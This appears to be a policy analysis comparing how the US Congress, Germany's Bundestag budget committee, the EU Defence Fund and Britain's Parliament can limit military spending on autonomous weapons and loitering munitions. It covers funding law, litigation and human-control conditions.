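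In 2025 a Pentagon official praised reconciliation money as "often colorless", meaning that it is often not tied to a particular type of spending, according to Federal News Network's *DoD’s $961 billion budget hinges on one-time reconciliation bill* (2025).

Putting the conditions in the reconciliation bill would be difficult. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a senator can object to provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, and keeping them takes 60 votes. A requirement that a human choose each target might not survive such an objection, although money to buy munitions would.

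Party discipline is also an obstacle. When the House Armed Services Committee considered its part of the 2025 bill, Democrats offered more than 20 amendments. One would have withheld $112 billion until investigators finished examining how Hegseth had shared sensitive military information on his phone. The committee adopted none of them, according to Military Times' *Defense budget debate devolves into fight over Hegseth’s controversies* (2025).

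After the law passed, the leaders of the defence committees sent the Pentagon their own breakdown of the money and asked for a spending plan by late August 2025. The Pentagon missed the deadline, and Bloomberg Government's *Limited Pushback Gives Trump Path to Full Defense Budget Control* (2025) found no public protest from the committee leaders. In February 2026, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defence appropriations, was still asking how the department was spending the first $150 billion, according to Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026).

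These weaknesses matter only if a reconciliation bill passes, and the Pentagon is taking a serious risk by relying on one. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said in June that another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*).

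### After the November elections

By 3 December 2026, Congress had passed neither the reconciliation request nor a full-year defence appropriation for fiscal 2027. The reconciliation plan that had advanced furthest was a House budget resolution in July, which allowed $60 billion for defence, mainly for munitions and the war with Iran, but the Senate had not acted on it. On 18 November John Thune, the Republican majority leader, called it an "open question" whether his party had the votes for the administration's package, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*.

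Once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, Republicans will not be able to pass a reconciliation bill on their own, and the group would then depend on annual appropriations. The House and Senate armed services committees and House appropriators each supported the $1.0 billion request, and Senate appropriators proposed $3 billion more. Legal 500 considers a year-long stopgap a distinct possibility. That could leave the group with much less, because stopgaps generally hold programmes near the previous year's level, and the group's was about $226 million.

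The Pentagon could try to make up the difference. Hurst has acknowledged that some priorities might have to move into the regular budget or wait until fiscal 2028, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Smith reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect cheap autonomous ones. Such a cut would be far too large for quiet reprogramming, so Congress could approve or refuse it.

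The new majorities will find it harder to recover money that Congress has already provided. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. Roughly $75 billion remained uncommitted. Some of it will still be available in January, but Trump could veto a bill to cancel it.

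The election may already have improved Democrats' bargaining position. In *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report that by early December, Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran while paying to replace used munitions. Neither Trump nor House Republicans had agreed to it.

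### The executive's case for flexibility

The executive's basic argument is that wars can create needs outside the budget calendar. Presidents accepted this long before modern transfer powers existed. After a British warship attacked an American frigate in 1807, Thomas Jefferson bought military supplies without an appropriation and asked Congress to approve the spending when it next met. Neumeister describes this as the normal practice in early emergencies. Congress still got a vote because Jefferson needed its approval afterward, whereas Obama did not need new money for Libya.

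Drones strengthen the argument. If an enemy learns to jam a munition's data link in March, the Army may need a different radio by May. With a narrow account for the old model, the Army would have to wait for a reprogramming decision or a new appropriation.

Detailed limits can also give a weapon's opponents a reason to delay. If half the money for the Army's munitions can't be spent until a certificate is issued, a rival office that dislikes the weapon can block that spending by delaying the tests until the money expires, without having to show that the munitions are dangerous.

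These are good reasons to let the Pentagon change radios, suppliers and quantities quickly, but weaker reasons to let it change who chooses the target, because Congress could fund several competing munitions from one account and still bar their autonomous modes. The 2025 law also casts some doubt on the promised speed. Its money has been committed slowly, and Senate appropriators pointed out that stopgap bills do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation, so those programmes can run out of money while others continue.

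### The Antideficiency Act, auditors and signing statements

The Antideficiency Act provides the main penalty for unlawful spending. It forbids officials to commit or spend more money than Congress has made available. GAO treats spending in defiance of a "none of the funds" clause as a violation, because Congress has made no money available for that activity. An agency must report violations to the president and Congress. An official who breaks the law knowingly and wilfully can be imprisoned for up to two years. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it seems never to have done so.

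GAO can investigate and publish a legal opinion, but the executive branch does not have to accept it. GAO can sue to make the executive branch release unlawfully withheld money, but it has no equivalent power to stop spending.

When a president signs a bill, he may also issue a signing statement announcing that he will not treat a limit in it as binding. The statement does not change the law, but it shows officials how he expects them to apply it.

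In May 2014, the Obama administration sent five Guantanamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. Congress had barred the use of funds to move detainees out of Guantanamo unless the defense secretary gave 30 days' notice, and the administration did not give it. When Obama signed a defense act in December 2013, he had said that such limits could be unconstitutional in some circumstances. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had broken both the funding condition and the Antideficiency Act by spending at least $988,400. The Pentagon disagreed, and nobody went to court over the money.

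A condition on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way. If a president believed waiting for the testing director's certificate endangered troops, he could order the purchase without it, and the officials who made it would have little reason to fear prosecution by his Justice Department.

### Who can sue

In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members of Congress challenged a law that let the president cancel individual spending items, arguing that it made their votes worth less. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that they had no standing to sue, which requires a concrete personal injury. It found that the loss of political power was too abstract and affected all members equally. The Court also attached some importance to the fact that neither chamber had authorised the suit.

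The next year, New York City and other parties who had lost money or benefits through the president's cancellations brought their own case, and the Court struck down the law. An unlawful purchase of munitions would produce few such plaintiffs, because most of the people at risk would live abroad and a taxpayer's objection would be too general for a court to hear. Even soldiers struggle to get a hearing. In 2016 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Nathan Smith, an Army captain who argued that Congress had not authorised the war he was helping to fight.

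The border-wall cases tested whether a whole chamber of Congress could enforce a funding limit in court. In February 2019 Congress provided $1.375 billion for border barriers, less than the $5.7 billion Trump had requested. He declared a national emergency and sought billions more from other accounts. The Pentagon used its transfer authority to move $2.5 billion into a counter-drug account that could pay for fencing, despite objections from House committee leaders.

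The Sierra Club, an environmental group whose members used land near the border, argued that Congress had "denied" this item. GAO sided with the Pentagon, reasoning that Congress had refused money to a different department. A trial judge blocked the spending, but in July 2019 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let it proceed, because the group probably had no right to enforce the transfer law. The Pentagon kept building while the case continued. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that the transfers were unlawful.

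The House had also sued, but a trial judge dismissed its case. In September 2020, another appeals court held that the House could sue over spending without an appropriation. The judges reasoned that the Constitution lets either chamber block spending by refusing to agree, so a president who spends anyway takes that power from the chamber itself. The House's suit therefore avoided one of the problems in *Raines*, where individual members had sued without their chamber's backing.

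President Biden halted construction in 2021, and the Supreme Court then vacated both appeals-court rulings, so the House's right to sue remains unsettled. Judges hesitate to hear such suits partly because Congress has other ways to defend itself, and partly because they do not want to settle every dispute between the elected branches. In a dispute over weapons, they would also worry about interfering with military operations.

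From January a Democratic House could at least authorise an institutional suit, and the Senate could join it. Neumeister argues that such suits can be worthwhile even if they fail, because they show that Congress takes its limits seriously and prevent the executive from treating silence as consent. But a suit would be little use against a weapon that the Army can buy in two months, because the case could take two years.

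### What Congress can do without the courts

Congress can make the money harder to move by dividing it into separate accounts. The Pentagon has already split its $53.6 billion request into five parts, so appropriators could give each part its own account and put the $16.9 billion for purchases under procurement. They could still allow transfers of up to 10% with advance notice, or about $1.7 billion from the purchasing account. If Congress funded targeting software one year at a time, the Pentagon would have to request that money again each year, but it would not have to renegotiate every airframe contract.

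The Senate can also use nominations. It will have to confirm the first head of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and a majority could refuse until the Pentagon handed over figures on how long operators spend reviewing targets. A single senator has less leverage. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for months to protest a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions. Much of the harm fell on officers who had no part in the policy, and he gave up most of the blockade without getting the policy changed.

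Hearings can put an official on record about where money went, and a committee that dislikes the answers can cut the next request, though hearings cannot stop a payment. Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500. The department has reason to take that oversight seriously even if no court ever enforces a funding limit. Rosenberg and Rainey report that Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, sees "zero" chance that Congress will approve the full yearly request and thinks Hegseth's combative approach to lawmakers has made matters worse.

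## What European parliaments have done

In Germany, a parliamentary committee votes on every large defence contract before the government signs it, whereas the US Congress votes on a weapon programme's money but rarely on its contracts. The European Union has written a limit on autonomous weapons into a funding law. In Britain, Parliament must regularly renew the law that keeps the country's armed forces under military discipline.

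### Germany's €25 million rule

The German defence ministry needs the consent of the budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before it signs a contract worth more than €25 million. This rule rests on long-standing parliamentary practice rather than the constitution. The finance ministry sends the committee a proposal for each such contract, and members from several parties examine it. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026), a committee agenda, lists a framework contract for medium-range loitering munitions. A Christian Democrat led the examination of that contract, alongside members from four other parties, three of them in opposition.

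The committee can approve a contract, postpone it, refuse it or attach conditions. The yearly budget can also lock money until the committee agrees to release it. In each case, the ministry cannot spend the money if the committee does nothing, and the chancellor has no veto. By contrast, the Pentagon can spend the four-year money in the American budget law of 2025 unless Congress passes a new law to stop it.

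In practice the committee nearly always agrees. In recent years it has approved about a hundred of these contracts a year. CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026) reports that seven were on the agenda for 4 November 2026, and hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026) reports that the committee approved six, worth almost €1.5 billion. It may have postponed the seventh rather than rejected it. Another batch in September covered combat boats, laser target designators and many kinds of ammunition, according to hartpunkt's *Haushaltsausschuss gibt grünes Licht für neue Rüstungsvorhaben* (2026). With so many contracts, members can examine only a few closely.

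### The dispute over armed drones

The committee's longest fight over drones concerned five Israeli Heron TPs, whose lease it approved in June 2018. The drones can carry missiles, but the contract did not include any. The governing parties, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, had agreed to decide about weapons only after a legal and ethical debate.

In December 2020 the German defence ministry wanted to arm its drones, but the Social Democrats refused. Supporters argued that a drone watching over a patrol should be able to protect it from an ambush. Opponents feared that killing from a distance would make force too easy to use, and that remotely piloted weapons would lead to autonomous ones. The party's leaders said the public debate had been too short. Their defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, disagreed and resigned from the post.

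After the 2021 election the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens and the Free Democrats. Their coalition agreement accepted armed drones under conditions and rejected lethal autonomous weapons outside human control. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the budget committee released about €150 million to arm the Heron TPs. The conditions ruled out fully automated attacks and killings outside an armed conflict, and required a Bundestag mandate for armed missions abroad.

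The ban on fully automated attacks comes close to a human-decision rule, and none of the American bills of 2026 has such a clear one. But the ban was a condition for only one type of drone, whose remote crew choose its targets anyway. German law already required a mandate for armed missions abroad. The 2020 refusal delayed the missiles by sixteen months, and the committee could delay them only because it had approved the aircraft and their weapons separately.

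### Loitering munitions in instalments

Germany took up loitering munitions later. Manufacturers demonstrated them to the German armed forces only at the end of 2025, and the committee seems to have first voted on buying them in quantity on 25 February 2026. IMI (2026), a German antimilitarist research group, described the proposals as the country's first purchase of dedicated attack drones.

The defence ministry wanted framework contracts with two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence, that could be worth €4.3 billion in total. The committee approved a first order of about €540 million and capped each company's contract at €1 billion, according to ZDFheute's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr*. The first order was for several thousand munitions from each company, mainly for a German brigade in Lithuania. The contracts run for seven years, according to DroneXL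 (2026), a drone news site.

Accounts differ on when the ministry must return to the committee for approval. Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) mentions new approval only for orders above the €1 billion caps. But ZDFheute, citing a draft of the decision, reports that the committee also wanted to approve each further order below the caps. A news agency report in MOPO's *„Wichtiger Schritt“: Bundeswehr bekommt Kamikazedrohnen* also describes new approval as a condition for further quantities, so the stricter version is probably right.

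Normally, one vote covers the whole value of a framework contract. Under the stricter version, if each later order were as large as the first, the ministry would need three more votes to reach the combined cap of €2 billion. It would also have to justify in detail any order above the caps and submit the prices for checking. Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* calls this "control-by-instalment".

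The committee was mainly worried about money. The cap was meant to stop companies from profiting from promises about weapons still in development, according to taz's *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag*. The Left party doubted that the munitions had passed the necessary tests. The Greens objected to Peter Thiel, an American investor close to Trump, holding a stake in Stark. Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, answered that Thiel held less than 10% and had no access to operations. He also said that nobody knew whether drones would still dominate the war in Ukraine in five years, which is a good argument for buying drones in instalments.

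None of the reported conditions concerned who chooses the target. ZDFheute describes munitions that circle until an operator orders an attack. Helsing, however, has advertised software that lets its HX-2 search for and re-identify targets without a continuous data link, while an operator stays "in or on the loop". An operator "on" the loop supervises and might not choose each target, so the difference between "in" and "on" would matter a good deal where the data link is jammed. IMI complained that Germans were debating whether the drones worked and hardly discussing what such weapons meant. In 2020, by contrast, the ethics of arming five drones had divided the German government.

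The committee could still use a later instalment to ask about human control. For example, it could refuse the next order until the ministry showed that a munition breaks off its attack if it loses its link to the operator before the operator has approved a target. The committee will have other occasions to ask, too. Philip Tassev reported in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt that the ministry later asked it to approve loitering munitions from a third company, Rheinmetall.

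### The European Union's funding exclusion

The European Defence Fund, which began with a budget of nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, pays for research and development by companies and institutes from several EU countries. Article 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which created the fund, bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice and engagement of targets in strikes "against humans". In *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, Turek (2024) calls the regulation the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

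The exclusion is narrower than it appears. The battalion commander's munitions attack radars, so a company could argue that their strikes are not "against humans", even if a strike would kill the radar's crew. The fund might then pay for the munitions even if no operator could control them. A munition that attacks soldiers could also qualify for funding if it had a mode in which an operator approves each target, because the regulation requires only the "possibility" of control. The regulation does not define "meaningful human control" or require armies to use the controlled mode. It also lets the fund support early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

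A separate rule in the same article, which may eventually matter more, bars the fund from supporting weapons that international law prohibits. According to the recitals, the introductory part of the law, eligibility should follow "developments in international law" (EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*). If the experts in Geneva produced a binding ban on some autonomous weapons, the fund's restrictions could extend to those weapons without a new EU law.

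A consortium applying for funding submits an ethics self-assessment, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses to identify proposals with serious ethical problems. Independent experts help to examine those proposals before the Commission signs a funding agreement. ENAAT (2025), a network of campaigners against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". Relying on them is a real weakness, since a company that wants a grant has little reason to describe its own project as an autonomous weapon. No refusal under the exclusion seems to be public. Companies may have avoided proposing forbidden projects, or the screening may have missed them.

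The EU has amended the regulation twice, most recently in December 2025, apparently without removing the exclusion. Two temporary programmes from 2023, for ammunition production and joint arms purchases, seem to use similar wording. It is less clear that a similar rule covers SAFE, a 2025 scheme that lends EU countries up to €150 billion for defence purchases, nearly twenty times the fund's original budget. The fund's budget period ends in 2027, so the EU will have to decide whether the fund's successor keeps the exclusion.

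The exclusion also applies only to EU funding, so a member state can develop or buy the same weapon with its own money. Article 10 did not apply to Germany's purchase of loitering munitions because Germany paid for them from its national budget.

### Renewing Britain's Armed Forces Act

Britain's system descends from the yearly Mutiny Acts. Parliament now passes a new Armed Forces Act every five years, as the House of Commons Library's *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26* (2026) explains. In the years in between, both chambers must approve an order that continues the Armed Forces Act 2006 for another year. The government's page on the *Armed Forces Bill 2026* describes the bill passed every five years as the way Parliament consents to armed forces in peacetime.

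The 2006 Act contains nearly all of the military justice system. If it lapsed, commanders could no longer punish soldiers for disobeying lawful orders, and courts martial could not try them. The armed forces would keep their weapons and their funding, which Parliament votes separately. Letting the Act lapse would therefore be a drastic way to object to one weapon, since it would damage discipline throughout the armed forces and leave that weapon in service.

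It would also affect machines less than people, because a loitering munition follows its program without the threat of a court martial. A legislature that controls an army through its soldiers' duty to obey therefore loses influence as machines replace soldiers.

The current Act expires at the end of 2026. The government introduced a bill in January to extend it to the end of 2031, and the Commons passed it on 22 June. MPs spent little of that time on whether to renew the Act. On 2 June they debated the clause on the Act's duration together with several other proposals, including one on plans for children with special educational needs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bill, not amended in the Select Committee, considered in Committee* (2026).

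Forces News' *Government defeat in Lords puts spotlight on military housing standards* reports that the government lost a House of Lords vote on military housing in October. The amendment set a legal standard for the single accommodation where many troops live. On 24 November the Commons rejected a Lords change, and the Lords considered its response on 1 December, according to the UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026). The bill had not become law by then, and the Act had less than a month left, though neither chamber seemed to want it to lapse.

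Human control of weapons played almost no part in the bill. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Committee of the Whole House* (2026) gives the changes Lords members had proposed by 26 August. They covered many subjects, including stalking, paternity leave, medical records and the rank of people who sit on courts martial, but not autonomous weapons or AI. In the Commons, a proposed clause would have let an authorised person approve the use of drones for testing and training, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Part 16E* (2026).

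Parliament had discussed the subject during the previous renewal. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* records a Lords debate, apparently from late 2021, in which a member recalled a government promise that British weapons "will always be under human control" and worried that ministers had since weakened their language. The resulting Act set no rule on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Baroness Helic, a Conservative, raised the issue again in a general debate on AI, according to UK Defence Journal (2026), but such debates cannot change the law.

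### The Lords inquiry of 2023

A special committee of the House of Lords studied the subject in much more depth. Its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons that legislators could use to regulate them, as Airforce Technology reported. It suggested separate definitions for fully and partially autonomous weapons. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the committee, wanted a way to amend the definition to account for unforeseen developments. The committee also called for human control throughout a weapon's life and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control.

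The government replied in February 2024 that it would not adopt a definition. It argued that one would bring no practical benefit and might become the starting point for a treaty banning some systems. It promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control but did not accept a new law. Its answer on the definition was weak, because the Pentagon has had one since 2012 without accepting a treaty.

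The British government's position had changed only a little by December 2026. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that people must remain responsible for the use of force and that weapons that select targets must provide for human involvement appropriate to the context, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Like the Pentagon's standard, this would probably permit the radar mission.

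### Comparing the three designs

The table compares what each parliament can stop and who can lift the limit.

| Design | What it can stop | Record | Who can lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| German contract approval | A purchase, or a later instalment of it | Delayed missiles for drones from 2020 to 2022; capped loitering munitions in 2026; approves most contracts | A majority of the budget committee |
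| EU funding exclusion | EU development money for a narrow class of weapons | No publicly known refusal | The European Parliament and the member governments, by a new law |
| UK Armed Forces Act renewal | The legal basis of military discipline | Parliament has renewed it every time in the modern era | Not applicable, because the Act lapses unless both chambers renew it |

The German system has the best record, but it depends heavily on the governing parties. The budget committee reflects the balance of parties in the Bundestag, so a united coalition can outvote the opposition. In 2020 the refusal came from inside the government. In 2026 the Left could object to the loitering munitions but not stop them, and the cap needed coalition members' support. A single-party government with a firm majority would probably face fewer refusals.

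The British government has even more control when one party has a majority in the Commons. The Lords can propose limits and delay the bill, but the Commons usually prevails. The Lords' best opportunity comes shortly before the Act expires, when ministers have little time to argue. Members could then demand a rule on autonomous weapons, as they did for housing, but they would have to be willing to risk the system of military discipline.

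The EU exclusion is durable and depends least on a governing majority, because the European Parliament and the member governments would both have to agree to repeal it. However, the Commission decides case by case what counts as meaningful control. The German committee can ask about a particular munition before it approves the money, but it has not yet made human control a condition for approving loitering munitions.

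Congress could not copy the German committee, because the Supreme Court's ruling against legislative vetoes prevents it from giving a committee a binding vote on releasing money. To approximate the German instalments, Congress would have to appropriate money for only the first order of munitions and require the Pentagon to request money for each later order. The president could veto the bill containing the money, but the veto would not fund another order.
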